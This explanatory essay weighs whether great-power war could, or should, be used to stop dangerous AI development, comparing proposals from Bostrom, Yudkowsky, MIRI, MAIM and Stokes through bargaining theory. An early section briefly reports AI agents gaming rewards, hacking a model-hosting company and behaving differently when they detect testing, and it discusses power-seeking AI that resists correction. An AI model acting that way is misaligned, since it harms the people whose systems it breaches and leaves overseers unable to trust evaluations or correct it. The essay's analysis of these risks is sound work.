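# Great-power war as a response to AI risk: whether it could work, what it would cost and whether it is right to argue for it

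## What is being claimed, and the argument in steps

A great-power war is a war in which the strongest states, today above all the United States, China and Russia, fight each other directly. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see such a war as a danger that competition over AI could create. A few argue that states should accept the risk of one, because they expect unchecked AI development to end in an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable lasting disaster, whether people lose control of AI systems or misuse them. These few disagree about how much force to use and against whom, and critics often attack a position they do not hold, partly because of confusion over terms.

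### The technology and the fear of losing control of it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which remains a theoretical possibility, is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper suggests it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

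Compute is the computing hardware, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. They also stress that chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects that a government can locate and control. A government can also destroy them, which is why discussions of force against AI so often turn to kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with bombs, missiles or drones rather than cyberattacks.

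By late 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do much of the engineering behind new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. They also point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing among other evidence an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the incident in August 2026. The most advanced systems can also often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as evidence of this.

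The fear of losing control of AI starts from how developers train it. They reward a system for its behaviour but learn little about the goals behind it, so systems with many different goals could behave equally well in training and then act differently in new circumstances. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, even without malice towards people. How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The same paper quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

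### Preventive and preemptive war

States have two defensive reasons for attacking early. A state begins a preventive war to stop a threat that it expects to grow but does not regard as imminent. It begins a preemptive war because it believes that an enemy attack is imminent. In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, Karl Mueller and colleagues explain that a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Their model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and their examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Osirak raid shows that a preventive attack need not be a full war, though the attacker cannot decide alone whether it becomes one.

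Preemption and prevention are often confused. The American national security strategy of 2002 used "preemption" to cover threats that were not imminent, and Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preemptive" attacks on AI projects that are still years from finished. Strictly speaking, a strike on a half-built AI project is preventive. The distinction is less clear near the end of such a project. If a rival were days away from a system it meant to use to disarm everyone else, a strike would look more like preemption, and RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum. The label matters because preemption usually counts as self-defence under international law, while prevention usually does not.

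### Two problems that a war might be meant to solve

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop or correct them. Rival dominance means that one state uses advanced AI to gain lasting power over the others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "strategic monopoly" in which one state can decide the fate of its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the more common phrase "decisive strategic advantage" and defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

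The loser's fate is less clear than these phrases suggest. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if its Communist Party has fallen or the country is no longer a great power. That would be a disaster for the party, but most Chinese people could survive it, unlike extinction. Such disempowerment may also never happen. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, because the winner would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear.

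Strategists tend to discuss the two problems together because either one gives a government a motive to sabotage a foreign AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the government faces a threat to its survival whether the foreigners lose control of a powerful AI or keep it. But a remedy for one problem can leave the other unchanged.

Suppose the United States fears that China is about to overtake it in AI, goes to war, destroys China's data centres and chip factories, and wins without ruining itself. China can no longer use AI to dominate anyone. But American laboratories are still using training methods that nobody knows how to make safe for a superintelligence. If those methods would have produced a system beyond human control in China, they will also produce one in the United States.

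A good reply is that a victor without rivals would be free to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about peaceful competition in 2024, when he argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes a government that wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that Washington does. War might also make the victor less careful. One participant in the online discussion *ai takeoff and nuclear war* expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile, and keener to rush for powerful AI. Another finds it just as plausible that the war would teach survivors to fear dangerous technologies. Both are guesses, and even if the second is right, the victor would still have to use the opportunity to deal with loss of control.

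A war can also shift the lead. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a conflict that leaves Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, under Chinese control. In this scenario, the American AI boom collapses and China's industry becomes the world's strongest by 2030 or earlier. One commenter adds that if the loss of Taiwan left the two countries with about equal compute, neither would have a lead to give up for the sake of safety. Another expects war to reduce the danger, because a collapse of trade and wrecked power grids would delay AI on both sides. Such a war might delay loss of control for years without settling which country dominates.

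### Five things a speaker may be doing

Someone who mentions war and AI together may be making any of five kinds of statement. The sentences in the table are invented.

| What the speaker is doing | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting war | "If America pulls a year ahead, China will bomb its data centres before it accepts defeat." | Evidence that states in this position usually hold back |
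| Describing a deterrent | "Neither side dares to sprint for superintelligence, because each knows that the other could wreck the project." | Evidence that sabotage would fail, or that governments do not believe in it |
| Threatening force | "If you begin that training run, we will destroy the building it runs in." | Signs of a bluff, or a likely response worse than the training run |
| Proposing force to enforce a treaty | "Members should be free to bomb an illegal data centre whose owner has ignored every warning." | A workable treaty without such a clause, or a violator too strong to bomb |
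| Recommending war | "We should fight China now, while a war can still stop superintelligence." | Failure of any step in the case for war |

Predicting a war does not commit the speaker to any preference about it. The blog essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which discusses a forecast written as a story about a race to superintelligence, suggests that China might consider kinetic strikes on American data centres if it saw that it was about to lose the race by three months. This is a claim about Chinese incentives, and someone who dreads such strikes could make it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race could lead states to go to war, either to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Patell and Guest find that published estimates of how likely this is vary dramatically.

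Descriptions and threats are harder to separate. The best-known case is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They first present MAIM as a fact, arguing that because sabotage is easy, it "already describes the strategic picture" that AI powers face. But they then advise states to make threats, by improving their cyberattacks on AI projects, making their readiness to attack common knowledge, and using the threat to obtain inspections. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes the proposal as advice to threaten. It describes the approach it rejects as one of "threats of preventive war" and offers an alternative to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other.

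The description is fair to part of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible measures from espionage, through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and strikes on data centres, up to broader hostilities. They think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary, so they do not recommend war. But they want the threat to work, which requires the other side to believe that the attacker would escalate as far as necessary. Someone who favours a threat, even while sincerely hoping it is never carried out, still has to say what should happen if the other side ignores it.

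Enforcing a treaty raises the same question, except that states have agreed on a rule beforehand and nobody uses force if everybody keeps it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that without the threat of force, states will break a treaty on AI. Enforcement might mean one air raid against a small country, but against China or the United States it could mean the great-power war that the treaty's supporters wanted to avoid.

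### The six premises

The case for war, put as strongly as its logic allows, runs like this:

1. An AI catastrophe is likely if development continues.
2. No peaceful means will stop it in time.
3. War would stop it, or delay it usefully.
4. The war would cost less than the catastrophe.
5. Starting the war would be permissible.
6. Arguing for the war in public does more good than harm.

If the first five steps hold, states may start such a war and have strong reason to. The sixth step is about whether a person should argue for it openly. Someone could accept the first five and still keep quiet, for example because open talk of war might frighten the other side into attacking first.

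This section grants the first premise, that AI catastrophe is likely, for the sake of argument. Many informed people reject it, but if the case for war fails even when catastrophe is likely, we can judge that case without settling the dispute about AI. Granting the premise still leaves some chance that things go well without a war. It also doesn't help a speaker whose real worry is that China will become the leading power. That speaker needs a separate argument that Chinese dominance would be comparably terrible, perhaps because it would make a totalitarian government permanent.

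The other five premises also need testing, and some peaceful means have already been proposed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and that 64 per cent of Americans polled by the institute wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Sceptics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over 53 billion dollars in investments. Patell and Guest propose that the United States find credible ways to promise not to use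 powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. Such a promise would be relevant to rival dominance and to the fear that leads to war, but much less so to loss of control.

The premises about effect and cost are matters of degree, and a little arithmetic keeps them honest. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe under the best peaceful policy, *q* the chance of catastrophe if there is a war, *L* the loss that a catastrophe would bring, and *W* the other costs of the war. In terms of expected harm, war comes out ahead only if

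(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *W*.

A large *L* is not enough to justify war. If peaceful policy leaves a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and war leaves 45, war lowers the risk by only five percentage points, and *W* has to include the chance that the war does lasting damage to civilisation. The calculation is different for a state that only threatens war, because it suffers the harms of war only if the threat fails and gains whenever the other side gives way.

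The whole argument can be improbable even if each step looks plausible on its own. Suppose a reader gives each of the four premises, from the failure of peaceful means to the permissibility of war, a 70 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

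## Who has proposed force against AI projects, and on what terms

The best-known proposals for force against AI projects are usually for a strike on a data centre or a threat to carry one out. None is for one great power to start a war with another, but their proponents accept some risk that a war follows. They differ a lot in how much risk they accept and in which countries they would be willing to attack.

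### Bostrom's last resort

The idea of using force to prevent an AI catastrophe is older than the present AI industry. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the events that could end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. The paper also recommended "last-resort readiness for preemptive action", meaning that a powerful state or a coalition should be prepared to violate another country's sovereignty if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe.

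Bostrom's worked example concerns nanotechnology rather than AI. In it, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Someone could use it to build self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere, and a defence against them is much harder to build. The designs may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. Bostrom would have a coalition of states regulate assemblers until a defence exists. The coalition would first press reluctant countries to join, and if persuasion failed it would use or threaten force.

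Bostrom argues that a country that decides to go ahead without regulation commits an act of aggression even if it has attacked nobody, because the decision puts the rest of the world in more danger than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. He says the attackers should still use no more force than they need, and perhaps compensate the people of the country they attack, most of whom had no part in the decision. He also wants the public to think about the moral question early, because a democracy without public support for an attack would wait for a visible demonstration of the danger, which might itself be the end of humanity.

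Most of what Bostrom calls preemptive action would be preventive under the definitions in RAND's study. His example also leaves out much of what makes the AI case hard. Everyone in it can see that catastrophe is very likely without action, and he does not discuss a target that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Yudkowsky's rogue data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to AI in TIME magazine in March 2023. He is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He expected that if anyone used present methods to build an AI much smarter than people, it would kill everyone, and he thought that learning to build one safely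 could easily take thirty years.

He therefore asked for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold.

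Yudkowsky's call for force comes at the end of that list. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to declare in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

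Some readers concluded that he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He later clarified that he meant conventional strikes and that he still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the target. But he confirmed that the coalition should strike even if the target has nuclear weapons and has threatened to retaliate with them.

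In the clarification, Yudkowsky imagines that Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could kill their entire populations, and Russia starts to build a GPU cluster for one. He thinks the three would see destroying the cluster as in their interest even if they were certain that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Russia might not realise this. It might go ahead with the cluster, expecting a firm nuclear threat to make the coalition back down, and end up in a war that neither side wanted. So the coalition has to announce well in advance what it will do. Yudkowsky blames a similar lack of clarity for the start of both world wars. He adds that the advice would hold even if the coalition were wrong about AI, since the danger of miscalculation depends on what its members believe and how they will act.

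That is a good argument for announcing a commitment that a coalition already has, but it does not show that the coalition should have it. The example also goes further than the article did. It replaces "some risk" of a nuclear exchange with certain nuclear retaliation, accepted in order to prevent a training run that only might kill everyone. Whether accepting that makes sense depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain. A reader who puts it at 10 per cent, and thinks one airstrike would halve that, would be accepting a nuclear attack on at least one large country to reduce the risk by five percentage points.

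Critics also objected that this is not treaty enforcement, because the states under threat never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky concedes that most agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories, and he calls his plan extraordinary. He thinks it has to be, because a ban that every country had to join voluntarily would never happen. His precedent for attacking a state that has agreed to nothing is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons then, so the raid is no guide to the Russian case.

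Defenders of the article reply that force would come last, after diplomacy and probably sanctions, and that a country facing all the major powers together might shut its data centre down. This is plausible for a small country. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan, and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create better options.

### The 2025 book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They propose that states gather all computing power capable of training more advanced AI in places that inspectors from several countries can monitor. Since nobody knows how much computing power is safe, they suggest a low threshold, making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring.

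Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia are all worried about AI, but another nuclear power considers the fear childish and starts to build a data centre to push AI further. They say the four should explain that the project terrifies them and ask the country to stop. If it goes on building, the four should warn that they will destroy the data centre, and then do it with cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional airstrikes. A threat of nuclear retaliation should not deter them, because Yudkowsky and Soares think data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons can. The country could join the treaty at any point, with the same rights and duties as everyone else.

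Yudkowsky still accepts striking a nuclear-armed state, as he did in 2023. But Russia, the hold-out in his earlier clarification, is in the book one of the countries giving the warning. As long as the United States, China and Russia stay on the same side, enforcement cannot turn into a great-power war, although it could still turn into a nuclear one. The hard part of the plan now comes earlier, in getting the three to agree.

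In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team wrote the idea up as a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of common estimates for the number used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. They would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

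The draft calls the use of force "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, members may sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy hardware. The target may be another member or a state that never joined. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the members taking it should keep harm to civilians low.

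Members also promise not to treat a measured protective action against themselves as a provocation, and not to retaliate for it. No other proposal here includes a way to stop an enforcement strike from growing into a war. The promise might work between members who both still want the treaty. But a government that has decided to cheat on a ban on superintelligence has already broken a more important promise and may not keep this one, and states outside the treaty never made it. The drafters accept that the political will for any such agreement does not yet exist.

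### How MAIM would work

Yudkowsky and MIRI's proposals depend on governments agreeing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that requires neither this agreement nor a treaty. They expect restraint to result from each state acting in its own interest.

The reasoning starts from the premise that a state has a motive to interfere when it sees a rival heading for superintelligence and fears for its survival.

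It also has the means, because an advanced AI project has many weak points. Insiders can tamper with a model or its training data, out of conviction or under blackmail. Hackers can quietly degrade a training run so that the system is worse than its makers expect. If secrecy no longer matters, an attacker can disable the data centre or the power stations that supply it. Missiles would also work, since a large data centre cannot move and is hard to hide.

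The rival expects that a sprint for superintelligence would provoke an attack and probably fail, so it does not begin one. Other states reason the same way about their own projects. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because it could not survive the retaliation.

The kind of sprint that most worries the authors is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one with little human involvement. The first state to start one might gain a lead that nobody could close. Ordinary commercial AI would continue, and the authors want states to keep competing in it.

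To keep the stand-off stable, they also suggest that governments explain to each other how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. The stand-off also depends on data centres staying vulnerable, which is against the interests of the companies that pay for them.

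Hendrycks and colleagues state that their paper does not advocate attacks, and they write cautiously about missiles, saying that if milder sabotage fails, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters". One commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the paper, disliked this style. He thought the authors presented outcomes they wanted as inevitable while also arguing that those outcomes were good, which looked to him like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he praised them for discussing conventional strikes so openly, a subject others had avoided.

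In most discussions of MAIM, the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. But the logic applies to any pair of rivals, and IAPS suggests that Russia may have a stronger motive to attack than China, because Russia has no other way to compete, while China could still hope to win the race or at least keep up.

### Objections to MAIM as a deterrent

Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, so a government that receives an uncertain warning can wait if its own weapons would survive a first strike. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. Waiting is therefore dangerous, and a false alarm can lead directly to an attack. Karl Mueller, the lead author of the RAND study on preventive war, pointed out this difference in a 2025 commentary with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr. They consider MAIM closer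 to a threat of preventive attack than to MAD.

The other objections concern whether the threat would deter anyone. A simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose a government is deciding whether to sprint. Let *d* be the chance that its rival detects the sprint in time, *a* the chance that the rival then attacks, and *e* the chance that the attack works. The chance that the sprint gets stopped is *s* = *d* × *a* × *e*. Let *V* be what the government gains if it succeeds and *K* what it loses if the rival stops it. Leaving aside the damage from attacks that fail, the threat deters the government only if

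*s* × *K* > (1 − *s*) × *V*.

If *d*, *a* and *e* are each 90 per cent, *s* is about 73 per cent, and the threat works if the loss is more than about two fifths of the gain. If each is 70 per cent, *s* falls to 34 per cent, and the loss has to be nearly twice the gain. Moderate doubts about each step therefore make the deterrent weak, especially against a government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world. A government that feared losing control of the system would see less to gain and be easier to deter.

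In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 article, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold challenges the first number, *d*. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but this is a poor guide to how good an AI system is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised foreign observers with a model much better than they had expected from its reputed computing budget. A decisive advance might also come too quickly for a government to notice it, agree on what it means and act. The opposite mistake is just as serious, because a state that wrongly believes its rival is about to succeed might attack a harmless project. Arnold adds that the spying needed to avoid such mistakes could itself provoke a conflict.

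A clear red line would help, but AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear test. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised this objection, among others, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, also from 2025. Even an intelligence recursion would probably arrive gradually, as AI systems took over one research task after another, and a laboratory might cross the line without deciding to. The rival would then have to either attack over an ambiguous change or wait for a clearer one that might come too late.

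The leader may also doubt that the other side would dare to attack, since bombing a data centre in the United States or China means attacking a nuclear power over something that has not happened yet. That doubt is reasonable, but MAIM's threat is in one respect easier to believe than MAD's. Sabotaging a dangerous AI project may save the country that does it, whereas a country that has already been destroyed gains nothing by retaliating. The attacker also does not have to begin with a bomb, because the first steps in MAIM are secret or deniable. There is a separate dispute about how much time any of these attacks would gain, which is *e* in the model.

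In 2025 Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that states do not need perfect information about one another. Large AI projects employ many people and guard their secrets badly, so a determined intelligence service could learn a good deal about what they are doing. The red lines do not have to be exact from the start either, since governments can clarify them by talking to each other, and some vagueness is normal in deterrence. Their main argument is that deterrence is the best option available, because a race without any deterrent would be more dangerous and a treaty could not be enforced without one.

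Espionage is a fair answer to the claim that governments would not know what their rivals were doing, but it is less convincing on speed. A spy can report that a laboratory has automated much of its research, but the government at home still has to judge, perhaps within weeks, whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The comparison with alternatives is also incomplete, because a weak deterrent can be worse than none. The leader may sprint ahead despite the threat, and the follower may still feel obliged to attack.

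### What Stokes wrote and what the press reported

The most recent proposal is *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that Jacob Stokes published on 27 August 2026 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the centre's Indo-Pacific security programme. Newspaper coverage has made it harder to establish what his report proposes than what the earlier proposals do.

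In his summary, Stokes recommends that American policymakers hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He also wants them to open diplomatic channels with China on AI and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions bombing.

A week later, the headlines focused almost entirely on military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, highlighted the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* includes a longer quotation in which Stokes calls kinetic attacks the "final option", the most dangerous and the one with the greatest risk of escalation.

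The lines about munitions and the final option seem to be Stokes's written words, though the evidence for this is the press's attribution. Both outlets credit an earlier newspaper story but print sentences that it lacks, so at least one of them probably quoted from the body of the report. The press is therefore unlikely to have made up the quotations, although some online readers accused it of doing so when they could not find the words in the summary.

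As Wilkins quotes him, Stokes writes that a "laggard state", meaning whichever country is behind, *could* try to sabotage the leader's AGI. TechRadar quotes the same sentence but introduces it by claiming that the United States *should* do so, which turns one of several listed options into advice. Stokes declines to judge whether AGI will arrive and only assumes for the sake of argument that it is imminent or already exists, but Wilkins and TechRadar also both report that he treats it as inevitable.

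Other quotations come from an online event on Thursday 3 September, where Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He also said that thinking through the particulars would help policymakers work backwards from the technology to policy, as an earlier generation had done with nuclear weapons. At least one account attached this remark to the written passage on bombing, as if it were part of the report. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry response in Chinese state media, correctly presents it as speech but leaves out the comparison with nuclear weapons. The event may have been a debate that CNAS's newsletter *Sharper* (2026) announced for that day, although that debate was about openly released AI models.

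Taken together, Stokes's written and spoken remarks amount to a request for planning. According to press accounts of the full report, he wants the government to consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before the system exists. Officials would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk that the strikes lead to a general war. He does not say that they should go ahead. After a scenario exercise, officials might well conclude that they should not, which would be useful to know before a crisis.

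Stokes nevertheless sets the lowest trigger of any of these proposals. Yudkowsky would bomb to prevent what he regards as near-certain extinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence. Stokes is considering AGI, which might be no better than a capable human at most tasks, and he wants the exercise to cover a case in which China reaches it first through what he calls a "surprise technological breakthrough". Yet he also argues in the summary that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If he is right, the case for bombing is weak even for someone who fears Chinese dominance. Stokes does list loss of control among the ways AGI could change the balance of power, but a strike on China alone would not remove that danger.

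### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would use force | Against whom | Trigger | Risk of war accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | A powerful state or a coalition | States that refuse to regulate a technology that could end humanity | Persuasion has failed and catastrophe is otherwise likely | Not specified, but the force should be no greater than necessary |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A coalition that includes nuclear powers | Any country outside the ban, with or without nuclear weapons | Construction of a large GPU cluster | Nuclear retaliation by the target, even if it is certain |
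| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | The major powers together | A hold-out, even a nuclear-armed one | The hold-out keeps building an advanced AI data centre despite warnings and an offer of membership | Nuclear retaliation by the target |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Treaty members, with the United States and China in the lead | Members and non-members | Credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence, normally after milder measures | Some escalation, which members try to limit by promising not to retaliate |
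| MAIM, 2025 | Any state that feels threatened | A rival's AI project | A bid for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion | Escalation as far as broader hostilities, which the authors hope the threat will prevent |
| Stokes for CNAS, 2026 | The United States | Chinese data centres | China is close to AGI or has reached it first | General war, as a danger for planners to weigh before any decision |

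## Whether a war over AI could become unavoidable

The second premise of the case for war is that no peaceful means will stop dangerous AI development in time. People who accept it often also say that a war over AI is unavoidable. That is a separate claim, since governments could fail to agree on any limits and still never fight. But the same theory lends support to both claims, because it explains why states sometimes cannot reach an agreement to avoid a war that would leave them worse off.

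### Why states fight when both would lose by it

War destroys part of whatever two governments are fighting over, so there should be a way to divide it that leaves both better off than a war would. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. Both do better if the weak country hands over about 80 per cent of the expected spoils without a fight.

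In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why leaders fail to find a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. He does not think it is enough to say that no world government exists to stop them from going to war, or that the attacker expects to gain more than it loses. Neither explains why they didn't settle on a deal that avoided the losses of war.

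He finds two good answers that apply even to rational leaders. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reason to bluff. The Soviet Union is said to have flown the same fighter planes over a military parade more than once so that foreigners would overcount them. AI makes bluffing easier, because it is hard to judge how good a rival's systems are. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each expecting to win.

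Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. This can cause a war even if both governments know everything about each other. The declining state may go to war even if it expects no attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and nobody will be able to enforce a promise to keep those terms generous.

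Even if only one state can come first in AI, that alone need not cause war. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly impossible to share, since states can compensate each other with something else or even draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that both sides would prefer some agreement to fighting even over a prize that they cannot divide. The problem is again that they cannot bind themselves to keep the agreement, since whoever lost a draw for superintelligence would have every reason to go on building.

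Powell also finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem that can lead to war, including those behind preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over territory that makes its owner stronger. A rising state can make up for a small shift with immediate concessions, but if a large shift comes all at once, it may have too little to offer in time.

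### A worked example

Suppose two states are dividing something valuable, such as influence over the world economy. Having all of it is worth 1 in the present and 3 in the future, so 4 is at stake. One state is about to fall behind in AI, and its probability of winning a war would drop from 0.6 today to 0.1 after its rival's breakthrough. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* whether it wins or loses.

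Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 4 − *c*, or 2.4 − *c*. To see what peace is worth, start with the future. Once the rival has pulled ahead, the declining state could still fight for what remains, which would be worth 0.1 × 3 − *c*, or 0.3 − *c*. The rival will concede that much to avoid a war, and if *c* is above 0.3 it will concede nothing. In the present it can be more generous, but the most it can hand over is everything, which is worth 1. So peace is worth at most

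1 + max(0, 0.3 − *c*).

War is the better option if 2.4 − *c* is larger than this, which is true whenever *c* is below 1.4, about a third of everything at stake.

| Cost of war, *c* | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | War |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | Peace |

If war costs each state 0.2, both would prefer a deal in which the rival gives up all of the present and 1.3 of the future. The declining state would get 2.3 instead of the 2.2 it expects from fighting, and the rival would keep 1.7 instead of 0.4 × 4 − 0.2, or 1.4. But when the time came to hand over the 1.3, the rival would be strong enough to get away with handing over only 0.1. Both governments know this today, so the deal fails, even though neither is eager for war or mistaken about the other.

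Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in, its rival would have to keep treating it well, and the declining state would not need to fight now.

In his more general model the game goes on forever. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later, and let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that governments give to the next period compared with this one. As long as the declining state could still credibly threaten a war later, it does better to attack now if

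*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

A bigger jump from *p*₁ to *p*₂ makes attack more attractive. So does patience, because a patient government cares more about the long future in which it will be weak.

### What nuclear weapons do to the calculation

Between the United States and China, *c* is far above 0.2. If each side lost several cities, *c* could easily exceed 2, and perhaps even the 4 to be won. With the example's other numbers unchanged, a *c* above 2 makes peace the better choice however far one side expects to fall behind.

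Nuclear weapons may also reduce how much AGI shifts the balance of power. Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the bigger and stronger side usually won a major conflict. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. A country that used AGI to become vastly richer would still have the same difficulty coercing a nuclear-armed rival.

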